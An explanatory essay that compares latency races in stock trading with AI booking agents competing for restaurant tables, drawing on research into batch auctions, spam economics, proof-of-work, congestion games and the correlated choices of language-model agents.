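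The average race was worth only about £2, and in about one in five the winner lost money because the price moved back. Winners' profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading, so an investor who trades £1 million of shares pays about £42 towards the race. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the race would cut the cost of trading immediately, rather than waiting for a better price, by 17%. They put the prize at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange, and their alternative calculations range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It measures the profits firms were racing for. The messages don't record what firms spent on equipment and engineers, and only in theory should the two amounts be similar.

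Booking platforms could run the same test on their own records, which include failed attempts. The test would work best for cancellations. If several accounts request a table within a second of its becoming free at three in the morning, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. At a noon release, requests bunch together anyway because everyone is waiting for noon, so close timing would not distinguish agents from people.

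### Making time stand still for a moment

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects requests for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treats them all as simultaneous. It then finds the price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers are offering, and all trades happen at that price.

In the example, if news arrives halfway through an interval, the owner of the stale offer has 50 milliseconds to cancel, which is far more than it needs. Even if it doesn't cancel, the nine snipers can no longer win by arriving early. They have to outbid each other until the price is close to $100.25, where no profit remains, so the owner sells its shares for about what they are worth. A lead of ten microseconds still helps if the news arrives so late that only the faster firm can respond before the interval ends, but that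 happens about once in 10,000 times, so hardly any firm would build a cable to gain that lead.

Exchanges have adopted batch auctions only as a supplement to continuous trading. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes periodic auctions of this kind at Cboe Europe and Deutsche Börse. When the European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed such auctions in 2019, it found that 99.9% of the orders took their price from a market elsewhere. A batch auction that takes its prices from a continuous market can work only while that market, and the speed race in it, continues.

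Other exchanges have tried speed bumps, which delay requests instead of batching them. The American exchange IEX holds up every incoming order for 350 microseconds. Because everyone faces the same delay, it doesn't change who arrives first, but it gives IEX time to update certain offers that track the wider market before a sniper can reach them. Aquilina and colleagues list speed-bump proposals from five exchanges between 2015 and 2019, including the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange.

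Taiwan's stock exchange has gone in the opposite direction. It ran batch auctions for years, shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and switched to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge cites research that found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced after the switch, while accuracy changed little for large companies. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. This counts more against slow auctions than against the ones Budish and colleagues want, which would run every tenth of a second.

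### Who profits from keeping the race

Exchanges have a financial reason not to adopt batch auctions. An exchange can't charge much for a trade, because traders can trade the same share on a competing exchange. But only the exchange itself can sell a place beside its computers and the fastest feed of its prices, and a firm must buy both to win races there. These products would lose most of their value under batch auctions.

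Budish has developed this argument with other economists. Its conclusion, as Adadurov and colleagues summarize it, is that established exchanges don't adopt the remedy because they make money selling speed. According to a summary of a talk by Budish, published by the investment firm a16z crypto, modern exchanges make their money from data and speed, not trading fees. The firms that win most of the races are also among an exchange's best customers, and they don't want the races to end.

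A booking platform would also benefit from a race in speed if it began charging agents for faster connections or early notice of cancellations. As long as it answers failed requests for free, it has an interest in limiting the race.

### What fast trading is good for

There may be reasons besides self-interest for keeping continuous trading. Aldridge reviews studies that credit computerised trading with narrower spreads and with prices that reflect new information sooner. Investors also pay much less to trade through a program than they once paid to trade through a person on a trading floor. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change from human to electronic markets made trading cheaper, but add that most of the improvement seems to date from the 1990s and the early to mid-2000s, when the race was still in milliseconds. It is therefore consistent to think that automation helped investors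 and that the later contest over microseconds did not.

Batching also has a drawback, because no one can trade between auctions. Someone who needs to sell at once has to wait half an interval on average, and news that breaks just after one auction can't affect the price until the next. A very short interval brings back some of the speed race, while a long one lets prices go out of date. A study that Adadurov and colleagues cite puts the best interval for a typical large American share at a few seconds, much longer than a tenth of a second. A simulation by Aldridge ranks batch auctions below ordinary exchanges, partly because urgent traders have to wait. These results depend on assumptions about how often news arrives and how impatient traders are, and the choice of interval remains open.

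Much of this objection does not apply to restaurant reservations. Nobody else needs to know at 12:00:01 what a table on the 14th is worth, so if a platform collected requests until one o'clock before assigning next month's tables, the delay would do diners very little harm. It would matter more when someone cancels a table at six and the restaurant has to fill it by seven.

### From stale prices to free tables

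A restaurant reservation is like a permanently stale offer, because its price stays at zero however many people want it. The table below compares the trading race with the two ways reservations become available to the public.

| | Stale share price | Cancelled table | Timed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts the race** | News about the share's value | Somebody gives up a booking | The clock |
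| **Who notices first** | All fast firms at once | Whichever agent checks next | Everyone who is waiting |
| **What the winner gains** | The gap between the old price and the new value | The diner's value for the table | The diner's value for the table |
| **Who tries to withdraw the offer** | The firm that posted it | Nobody | Nobody |

The main result carries over to both kinds of booking. If ten uncoordinated agents each check a page every 18 seconds, the rate in the 4 Charles case, one of them finds a cancelled table after about 1.6 seconds on average. If they all switch to checking every second, that falls to about a tenth of a second. Each owner still has one chance in ten of getting the table, and it is still worth $50, but the platform answers 36,000 requests an hour instead of 2,000.

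The restaurant gains nothing from filling the table a second and a half sooner. It can gain a good deal from the earlier switch from people to agents, because a table that comes free an hour before dinner may stay empty if everyone relies on an e-mail alert. As in trading, the first increases in speed are probably the useful ones.

Trading firms receive financial news as it happens and race to respond, but an agent usually learns that a cancellation has freed a table only by asking. Agents therefore compete on speed by sending more requests. A platform could end the constant checking by alerting every interested agent at the same instant, but each cancellation would then become a small timed release, which the quickest agent would win.

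The biggest mismatch between the model and bookings is that a booking's price is fixed. A trading firm that expects to lose to snipers widens its spread, so the cost of the race reaches investors through the price. A restaurant that doesn't charge for reservations has no spread to widen, so the burden stays with the agents' owners, the platform and people booking by hand. The fixed price also limits what a batch auction could do. Collecting requests for an hour would remove the reward for speed, but a hundred people who want the same table at the same price would still be tied. Trading venues can divide shares among tied buyers, but a restaurant can't divide a table for two among a hundred people, so a platform would need another way to choose, such as a batch lottery.

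Each diner wants one table, whereas a trading firm can win the same race hundreds of times a day. A $300 million cable makes sense only for someone who will use it constantly, so no diner would buy anything like it. A provider with millions of users might pay for faster software and spread the cost among them, but it would gain only against other providers' agents. If all ten agents chasing a table came from the same company, making them faster would still leave nine of its customers without one. Resellers are closer to trading firms because they can profit from as many tables as they can book.

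Speed is also more harmful in bookings because a table is worth more to some people than to others. The shares in the example are worth $100.25 to whichever firm gets them, so the race decides only who makes the profit. In bookings, someone who would pay $200 to take a dying parent to a favourite restaurant may lose the table to an agent whose owner would barely have paid $20, and that loss comes on top of the money both spent on trying.

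Agent developers have not settled how such conflicts should end. Aldridge points out that common technical standards now let agents use tools, make payments and prove who they are, but that none of these standards determines who gets a scarce resource. Each platform therefore has to decide that itself.

### When agents reward speed themselves

Speed can decide who wins even without a first-come, first-served rule, if the agent making the choice doesn't wait for alternatives. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from a simulated market built at Microsoft, where some AI agents acted for customers and others for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. In this market the businesses raced each other for customers, whereas personal agents compete for slots.

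Each customer wanted one to three particular items and one or two extras. A typical request was for a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, messaged businesses about details the directory left out, received priced offers and paid for one. It was instructed to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. A purchase that missed one requirement was worth nothing to the customer. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

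In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues recorded how often agents accepted the first, second and third offers to arrive. Agents took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the AI model and the type of business. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 did so least often, choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of answering first as 10- to 30-fold, though for GPT-4.1 it was only 4.5-fold. A business's place in the search results made almost no difference to the stronger models' choices.

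Accepting the first offer is sensible if the others are no better. The test of search results used three identical businesses, so if their offers were also identical, the agents' haste did their customers no harm. Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which varied how many search results the agents received, provides evidence that haste can do harm. With a hundred results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. More choice should not make a careful shopper worse off. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents wrote to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted whichever offer came back first, but they did not separate this cause from others, such as confusion over long lists.

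If customers' agents do behave this way, a restaurant gains more by answering a second sooner than by improving its food or lowering its prices. Its competitors then have to answer sooner too, and Bansal and colleagues warn of an "arms race for response speed". Unlike in stock trading, no exchange would have to approve an end to this race. A provider could tell its agents to wait a minute and compare the replies they had received, which amounts to a small batch auction run by the buyer. The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so those that now run personal agents may already wait longer before choosing.

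## Races in volume: spam, mass applications and flooded inboxes

An agent that is no faster than its rivals can still send more messages. It can check one restaurant's page more often, or write to fifty restaurants and keep whichever table it gets. Few people would spend an evening telephoning fifty restaurants, but for decades e-mail has let anyone with a list of addresses do something similar. Spam is the longest record of what happens when sending a message takes almost no money or effort but uses someone else's time or computing power.

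### Why spammers write to everyone

In the spring of 2008, a group of computer scientists measured a spam campaign by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent e-mail on its operators' orders. They ran several of the machines that relayed those orders and changed the links in messages that Storm would have sent anyway. The new links led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website, where the scientists could count the visitors.

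Over 26 days, the researchers tracked almost 348 million messages advertising the pharmacy. The recipients' mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. The copied pharmacy site had 10,522 visits, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages sent. Their orders would have come to $2,731.88.

A million messages therefore brought in about $7.86. Hiring someone to send them cost a little under $80 at the time, so a merchant who paid the usual rate would have lost money. The scientists suspected that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves, using machines and electricity that other people paid for. An additional million messages cost them almost nothing, so even $7.86 was worth having. The scientists estimated revenue of about $3.5 million a year by scaling up from the roughly 1.5% of the network they had observed, though 28 customers are a small sample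 for such an estimate.

The cheaper a message is, the less reason a sender has to choose recipients carefully. A firm that pays 50 cents to post a leaflet and earns $100 from each sale needs one buyer for every 200 leaflets, so it tries to find out who might be interested. Storm's operators could accept one buyer for every 12 million messages, and removing uninterested people from the list would have cost more than writing to them. A diner's agent may be in a similar position. If a message to a restaurant costs a hundredth of a cent and a table is worth $50, a 1 in 500,000 chance of success justifies sending it.

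Recipients bear most of the cost of spam. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. Other people lose about $100 for every dollar of spam revenue. The true ratio is probably higher, because the losses are for the US alone and the revenue is before expenses. By comparison, when the first diner got an agent, that diner gained almost everything the other diners lost.

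### Charging computing time for each message

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, suggested a remedy for junk email after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. Before sending each message, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle that might take ten seconds, though the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second. At ten seconds each, one computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day, but someone writing a few letters would hardly notice the delay.

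Their simplest puzzle is to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a given prime. If the prime is 23 and the remainder is 13, one answer is 6, because 6 × 6 is 36, which is 23 plus 13. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, while finding one takes about a thousand by known methods when the prime has about 300 digits. The gap grows with longer primes. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer can't solve it once and reuse the solution.

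Dwork and Naor also allowed exceptions. Recipients could keep a list of frequent correspondents whose mail needs no puzzle. A conference that wanted to write to thousands of researchers could pay a fee to a trusted office, which would know a shortcut for solving the puzzles.

It is hard to set the puzzle's difficulty so that it stops spammers without stopping everyone else. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated that no single setting would do both. They estimated that a computer used for spam cost about $1 a day for hardware, electricity and an internet connection, and that its owner would want another $1 a day in profit. Spammers had at times charged a tenth of a cent per message, so 2,000 messages a day would bring in the $2. To make spam unprofitable, the puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds per message, which would limit each computer to about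 2,000 messages a day.

Running costs matter much less to spammers who use other people's computers, as Storm's operators later did. Laurie and Clayton therefore repeated the calculation for a million hijacked machines. Bringing spam down to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take almost six minutes to solve.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, which is below both limits, but some people send far more. Laurie and Clayton looked at one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that limits of about this size would have prevented between 0.6% and 1.6% of them from sending all their mail. When the limits were applied by the hour, the share rose to between 5% and 13%. A spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, while an office worker may switch on a computer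 in the morning and send a dozen messages at once.

Gardner-Stephen answered in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* that only suspected spam should require proof of work. That would spare most honest senders, but it depends on a filter that can already recognise spam. If the filter can identify a message as spam with confidence, it can simply block it, so proof of work would be useful mainly in doubtful cases.

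The gap between ordinary and excessive use is wider on a booking page than in e-mail. A person hoping for a cancellation might look 20 times a day, while an agent working at the 4 Charles rate would look 4,800 times. But an owner with a flat subscription would pay nothing extra for the puzzles, because the provider's computers would solve them, much as hijacked machines do for spammers.

### Filters and proof of who is writing

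E-mail services came to rely mainly on filters, which sort messages after they arrive and charge honest senders nothing. Laurie and Clayton cite tests in which the best commercial filters of the time let through about six spam messages for every hundred legitimate ones. By 2023, Google said Gmail was stopping more than 99.9% of spam and other malicious mail, or nearly 15 billion messages a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). If one in a thousand still got through, about 15 million would reach inboxes each day.

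A filter reduces what a message is worth to the sender. If it blocks 999 of every 1,000 messages, the sender profits only if each message costs less than a thousandth of the previous break-even cost. A sender using hijacked machines may still have costs that low, and can make up for the blocked messages by sending a thousand times as many. Inboxes can therefore stay usable while the number of messages sent to them remains enormous.

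Filters work better when the sender can be identified, but for a long time it was easy to send e-mail under someone else's address. Authentication lets the receiving service check that a message comes from the domain it names, such as a company's web address. Google began to require some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

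In February 2024, Google introduced stricter rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires these senders to authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and avoid sending unwanted messages. Google counts all messages from a domain together, so the rules apply to a shop that sends 2,500 a day from its main address and 2,500 from a separate address for promotions. According to the City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*, the changes also affect mail to Yahoo and AOL accounts. In November 2025, Google stepped up enforcement, which includes rejecting messages that break the rules.

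Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's own figures on the effect. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail has a commercial interest in authentication. The message figures also count unauthenticated mail rather than spam, so a spammer who registers a domain and authenticates it drops out of the count without sending any less.

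Authentication gives the mail service a name to which it can attach a bad record. It also takes honest firms little effort, since they mostly set it up once, whereas they would have to solve a computing puzzle for every message. Both advantages probably help explain why authentication spread and computing puzzles did not.

Personal agents would get past most of these defences. An agent that writes to fifty restaurants sends far fewer than 5,000 messages, and each restaurant receives only one, naming a real person who would like to eat there. If a million people's agents do the same, restaurants receive 50 million messages, none of which is spam in the usual sense.

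### When every message is genuine

Suppose 100 diners want tables at 50 restaurants, and each restaurant can answer ten enquiries an evening. If each diner writes to four favourites and the requests are evenly spread, each restaurant receives eight and answers them all. If each diner's agent writes to all 50 restaurants, each restaurant receives 100 enquiries and answers ten. Each diner now gets an average of five replies instead of four, but on average fewer than one is from a favourite.

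If one diner went back to sending four messages while everyone else still wrote to all fifty restaurants, each message would have about a one in ten chance of a reply, and the diner would most likely get none. The diners are in the same prisoner's dilemma as before, except that they are now using up the restaurants' attention.

Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas, who also worked on the Camry bargaining experiment with Lee and Misra, simulated a larger market of this kind in Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*. The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each bears only a small part of the damage. The simulated customers were looking for contractors for jobs that were either easy to describe, such as mounting a television, or hard to describe, such as repairing a historic staircase.

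Each customer weighted six qualities, and the weights added up to one. The value of a match was the weighted average of the contractor's scores, minus the cost of searching. With only two qualities, a customer who puts 70% of the weight on price and 30% on punctuality would value a contractor who scores 0.5 on price and 1 on punctuality at 0.65, before subtracting the search cost. A match formed only if it was good enough for both sides.

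Krishnan and Imas first tested AI in a small market. Customers described what they wanted either on a standard form or in their own words, which a language model interpreted. The AI version produced better matches throughout. Most of the improvement came from the model's reading of the free text, and letting it ask follow-up questions added little. When each message took enough attention, having the platform assign contractors centrally worked better than having customers search, because it required fewer messages.

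Krishnan and Imas then increased the number of customers with agents until everyone had one. Contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare, the value of the matches after costs, fell by 88%. The researchers conclude that an agent gives a customer almost no advantage when everyone else has one too.

The fall in replies is larger than a full inbox alone would produce. The simulated contractors originally answered 48 of every 100 requests. At full adoption, those 100 requests became 500, and contractors answered ten, almost 80% fewer than before. The restaurants in the example, by contrast, kept answering as many messages as they could. Krishnan and Imas note that responding takes a lot of computing, but they don't explain why the total fell. Perhaps sorting the requests used up capacity needed for replies.

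Introducing prices recovered most of the lost welfare. Agents could trade through an exchange and show how strongly they wanted something by how much they would pay. The exchange also reduced the number of conversations. If 100 customers each contact 100 contractors, there are 10,000 conversations, but if they all deal only with an exchange, there are 200. Doubling both groups raises the total to 40,000 without an exchange and 400 with one.

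The simulation is better evidence for the mechanism than for the 88% figure. If extra messages are free for the sender and contractors can answer only so many, some congestion is inevitable. How much depends on how many messages each agent sends and how many a contractor can handle, and Krishnan and Imas report neither. They also don't describe contractors filtering requests or favouring returning customers, or agents writing to fewer contractors once replies become scarce. Real markets would probably adjust in some of these ways.

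Prices may also work less well outside the simulation, where someone may offer more for a contractor because they are richer, not because they need the job done more. Tables in the same dining room differ much less than contractors do, so a restaurant booking platform would lose less from poor matches.

Contacting more candidates may not lead to a better choice. Krishnan and Imas discuss a theoretical result by the economist Annie Liang about AI stand-ins for people, for instance in dating. If personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person is better than searching through an unlimited number of AI versions, because the errors in the AI versions outweigh the benefit of having more choice.

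Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, cites the 88% as a sign that agents need well-designed markets. It adds that trust is a second shared resource, since one agent's failure may make people less willing to use any agent. That is plausible, but the simulation, as Krishnan and Imas describe it, doesn't model trust, so it doesn't support this claim.

### Applications that take no effort to write

Employers can run out of attention in the same way and may also lose information. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make this point in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter mostly hopeful about agents. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs, the costs of using markets, strongly influence how firms are organised. Finding a supplier, negotiating and checking that the other side keeps its promises all take time. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do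 much of this very cheaply, so that people can compare more offers and firms profit less from customers' mistakes.

Shahidi and colleagues' main warning about volume concerns cover letters. If writing a letter for a particular job takes almost no effort with AI, employers may receive so many that screening costs rise and the right candidate becomes harder to find. It still makes sense for each applicant to use AI. The researchers cite evidence that software help with application essays increased hiring rates, but some of the gain from such help may come at the expense of applicants without it, and that part would disappear if everyone had the same help.

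A letter that takes effort works as a signal, an action that reveals something because not everyone would find it worth the effort. Suppose 100 people see a job advertisement, and 20 badly want the job while 80 are mildly interested. If a good letter takes an evening, perhaps only the 20 write one, and an employer with time to read 20 letters reads all of theirs. If an agent can write the letter in seconds, all 100 apply. The employer still reads 20, now chosen more or less at random, so on average only four come from people who badly want the job, and the other 16 lose their chance to people who are mildly interested.

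It is less clear how far this has already happened. Shahidi and colleagues say that AI "may" flood employers, and they cite a June 2025 *New York Times* article with a headline about employers buried in AI-generated résumés. Complaints about the number of applications don't establish that employers now hire worse people. Employers could give more weight to references, work tests or interviews, which would limit the damage but take more of their time.

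Restaurant requests may also be losing their value as a signal of intent. Someone who phoned three times for a table probably meant to turn up, but an agent's request is much weaker evidence of its owner's intentions. That would fit the complaint from the Golden Steer's co-owner that AI bookings are the most likely to fall through.

Shahidi and colleagues also see a way for agents to reduce the number of applications. In the deferred acceptance algorithm, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each applicant submits one ranking of jobs and each employer one ranking of applicants. A computer then works through the following steps:

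1. Each applicant applies to their first choice.
2. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of openings, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected applicant applies to the next job on their list, and employers may drop someone they had kept if a better applicant arrives.
4. The process ends when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply.

At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they have. Applicants also can't gain by lying about their preferences, and the computer handles all the intermediate applications, so they don't fill employers' inboxes.

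Few labour markets work this way, partly because people find it hard to rank hundreds of options. Krishnan and Imas describe an experiment by Benjamin Manning, Gili Rusak and John Horton in which people wrote a few paragraphs about the job they wanted and then ranked between 10 and 100 jobs. Their rankings became less reliable as the list grew, while an AI that worked from the paragraphs did much better with long lists. An agent's ability to process long lists lets it apply everywhere. It could instead use that ability to submit one good ranking, but only if employers agree to use a common system.

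### Paying in money instead of computing

Where no such system exists, platforms can charge for messages now that sending them takes little effort. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites may charge for each post, and point to "pay-per-crawl", a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge agents for access. They call the logic Pigouvian, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others.

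Charging money has an advantage over Dwork and Naor's puzzles, because someone else can use the money afterwards. In the example of 100 diners competing for ten tables, diners spend $472 whatever an attempt costs, and a higher cost only means fewer attempts. The table below assumes that each attempt uses one cent of the diner's computing and a tenth of a cent of the platform's. It then adds either a puzzle that uses another 49 cents of computing or a 49-cent fee.

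| | No charge | Puzzle | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts** | about 47,000 | about 940 | about 940 |
| **Diners' total spending** | $472 | $472 | $472 |
| **Part that the platform receives** | $0 | $0 | $463 |
| **Platform's cost of answering** | $47 | $1 | $1 |
| **Total used up** | $519 | $473 | $10 |

The puzzle and the fee both reduce the load on the platform, but with the puzzle, diners waste as much as before. The fee turns nearly all of that waste into income for the platform. Diners are no better off unless the platform returns some of the money, for example through cheaper meals. Dwork and Naor similarly thought their bulk-mail fee could go to the recipients.

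A fee that covers only the platform's own cost would change much less. At a tenth of a cent, attempts would fall from about 47,000 to 43,000 and the total used up from $519 to $472. The diners would be paying for the platform resources they use, but they would still be wasting their own.

### Failed transactions on blockchains

Trading on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, is a close parallel because bots there compete by offering higher fees as well as by sending more transactions. Suppose a user's large sale pushes a coin's price down to $99 on one exchange while it stays at $100 elsewhere. As with a stale share price, only the first bot to buy makes a profit, because its purchase pushes the price back up.

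On the Ethereum blockchain, bots can see a user's sale in a public waiting area before it goes through. Each bot tries to place its own transaction directly behind the sale, which is called backrunning. Macpherson (2024), in *Do backrun auctions protect traders?*, describes this competition as "complex and subtle bidding and timing games". If a higher fee secures an earlier place, bots can keep outbidding each other until the fee is close to the profit.

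When transactions are cheap and their order is largely random, a bot may do better by sending the same one many times. Suppose ten bots compete for a $10 profit, each transaction costs a cent, and the network picks at random which transaction goes first. As in the raffle, each bot in equilibrium spends 90 cents on 90 copies. Together the bots spend $9 to compete for $10, and the network has to process 900 transactions, 899 of which fail.

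Macpherson points out that excessive messages and failed transactions congest Ethereum itself, but does not measure the effect. One transaction is usually enough to correct the price, so the others are unnecessary. Several services therefore run a separate auction in which bots bid for the position behind a user's trade, and only the winner's transaction goes to the blockchain. A booking platform could do something similar by letting agents register their interest in a separate queue and inviting only one to book when a table comes free.

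In the separate auctions, a bot that expects to win two positions in a row can push the price up before a user's purchase and profit from it afterwards. Macpherson finds that this manipulation vanishes as the chance of winning consecutive positions approaches zero, so it matters most when a few traders dominate. A ban on winning twice in a row would do little, because one trader can operate several bots under different names. A diner could get around a restaurant's queue in the same way by using three e-mail addresses.

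## Congestion: why similar agents collide

Suppose a restaurant has ten tables free on Saturday, one for every half-hour from six o'clock to half past ten, and ten diners each want one. Each diner's agent makes a single attempt and then stops, so no agent puts extra effort into beating the others. If all ten agents ask for eight o'clock, one diner gets a table and the other nine get nothing, even though nine tables stay empty.

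Congestion is the loss that arises when more agents try for a resource than it can serve. Tables can stay empty while people who want them go without, whereas in a contest diners take every table and the waste is the effort they put into trying. A cap on attempts would not help diners whose agents each try only once.

### Choices that are good only while few others make them

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal described what are now called congestion games. Each player picks one or more resources, and the value of a resource to a player depends only on how many players picked it. Suppose ten agents choose between seven o'clock, when a restaurant has six tables, and nine o'clock, when it has four. A table is worth $50 at either hour, and the restaurant draws lots if more agents ask for an hour than it has tables. If all ten choose seven o'clock, each has a 60% chance of a table, worth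 $30. An agent that switches to nine o'clock gets a table for certain, worth $50. Three more agents gain by following it. All ten are then certain of a table, and the switching stops because a fifth agent at nine o'clock would have only an 80% chance, worth $40.

Rosenthal proved that such switching always ends in a Nash equilibrium. His proof uses a total that adds up, for each hour, what an agent would get there if it were alone, if there were two agents, and so on up to the number actually there. With all ten at seven o'clock, the total is $50 six times, then about $43, $37.50, $33 and $30, or $444 in all. When one agent moves to nine o'clock, the total loses the $30 it was getting and gains the $50 it gets now. Every move that benefits an agent therefore raises the total by exactly what that agent gains. Ten agents can divide themselves between two hours in only so many ways, so the total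 can't rise forever and the switching must stop, in this case when the total reaches $500.

The argument holds only if agents move one at a time and can see where the others are. If all ten notice at once that nine o'clock is empty, they all move there, then notice that seven o'clock is empty and all move again.

The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated this difficulty in 1994 with the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if no more than 60 do. They can't consult each other, so each has to predict the attendance from past weeks. No method of prediction can work for everybody, because if everyone expects a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes. When Arthur simulated people using many different forecasting rules, attendance fluctuated from week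 to week but averaged about 60.

### What chance costs and what similarity adds

Agents that know nothing about each other can at least decide at random whether to try for a place. Suppose 100 agents compete for ten places and each tries with a probability of 10%. On average ten agents try, but about 42% of the time more than ten do. On average, 1.2 places stay empty and 1.2 of the agents that try get no place.

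Random choice works less well when agents also have to choose between slots. If the ten agents in the first example each pick a half-hour at random, any one agent misses a given table 90% of the time, and all ten miss it 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. On average, they fill about 6.5 of the ten tables. A perfect split happens about once in 2,800 tries. If all ten agents run the same model and it always picks eight o'clock, they fill only one table.

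Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for the cases between independence and complete agreement. If N agents each try with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of the number that try is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the 100 agents that each try 10% of the time choose independently, the number that try has a variance of 9, so it typically differs from the average of ten by about three, the square root of nine. A correlation of only 0.1 between agents raises the typical difference to about ten. Demand would then swing between almost nothing and twice what the system can serve, even though any two agents would hardly seem alike.

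Correlation makes overload more likely in the small games Mori and Johnson tested, but their conclusion does not hold in general. If 100 agents competing for ten places always made the same choice, they would all try together 10% of the time. Overload would occur in 10% of rounds, compared with 42% if they chose independently, but all 100 agents would arrive each time. On average, they would fill only one place per round instead of 8.8. The frequency of overload is therefore a poor measure of congestion without a count of the empty places.

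### Do copies of a model choose alike?

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. When they rewarded each participant for giving a different answer from a partner of the same kind, two people matched 3.5% of the time and two copies of the same model 27%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that an obscure answer would be best, but presumably two copies often chose the same obscure answer. When the reward was for matching, the models matched 72% of the time and people 31%.

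Suppose ten agents each choose one of ten tables. If each picked the same favourite about half the time and spread its other choices evenly, any two would pick the same table 27% of the time. The ten agents would fill about five tables on average, compared with 6.5 if they all chose at random.

Newer models may be better at avoiding each other's choices, at least in pairs. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single rounds of various games against copies of themselves, without communication. Games that reward different choices were the hardest, and several small models came close to the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better. They may have used their labels, Player 1 and Player 2, to choose differently, since identical players without labels cannot reliably do so. To save money, Sinishaw and colleagues did not test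 these two models in larger groups.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested groups of four copies of recent models. Each copy decided separately whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if a third of its members took part. The prompt also contained an identifier, a random 32-character string unrelated to the task. When each copy had its own identifier, the groups did about as well as if the copies had chosen independently at random. When all four copies had the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with the 19% and 22% that independent choices would have produced.

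The models apparently used the identifier to make a random choice. They behaved as if they read it as a number between 0 and 1 and took part when it was below one third. The identifiers use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, so an agent whose identifier begins with 2 (about 0.15) would take part, and one whose identifier begins with c (about 0.78) would not. This is a reasonable method if no other agent has the same identifier.

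Different identifiers can also cause trouble. One common type begins with the time of its creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond share their first digits. When agents had such identifiers, at least 93% of each model's copies took part instead of a third. When agents shared an identifier, telling them to choose randomly and independently reduced agreement, but 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Giving each agent its own random number worked, and in all 768 such cases the agent took part exactly when its number was below one third.

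Agents that watch the same restaurant read the same page of dates and times, so they share much of their input. Their owners' instructions differ, though, and Ballestero and colleagues found that copies matched less often when each had a different persona. An owner who asks for "Saturday, once the babysitter is here at half past seven" supplies some variety. An owner who asks only for a table on Saturday leaves the hour to the model, as thousands of others may do. A provider could reduce collisions by having ordinary software draw a random number for each agent, which takes almost no computation.

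### Language models at the El Farol bar

The experiments described so far involved one decision at a time. An agent that plays repeatedly can learn from earlier rounds, but if all agents see the same history, they may draw the same lesson.

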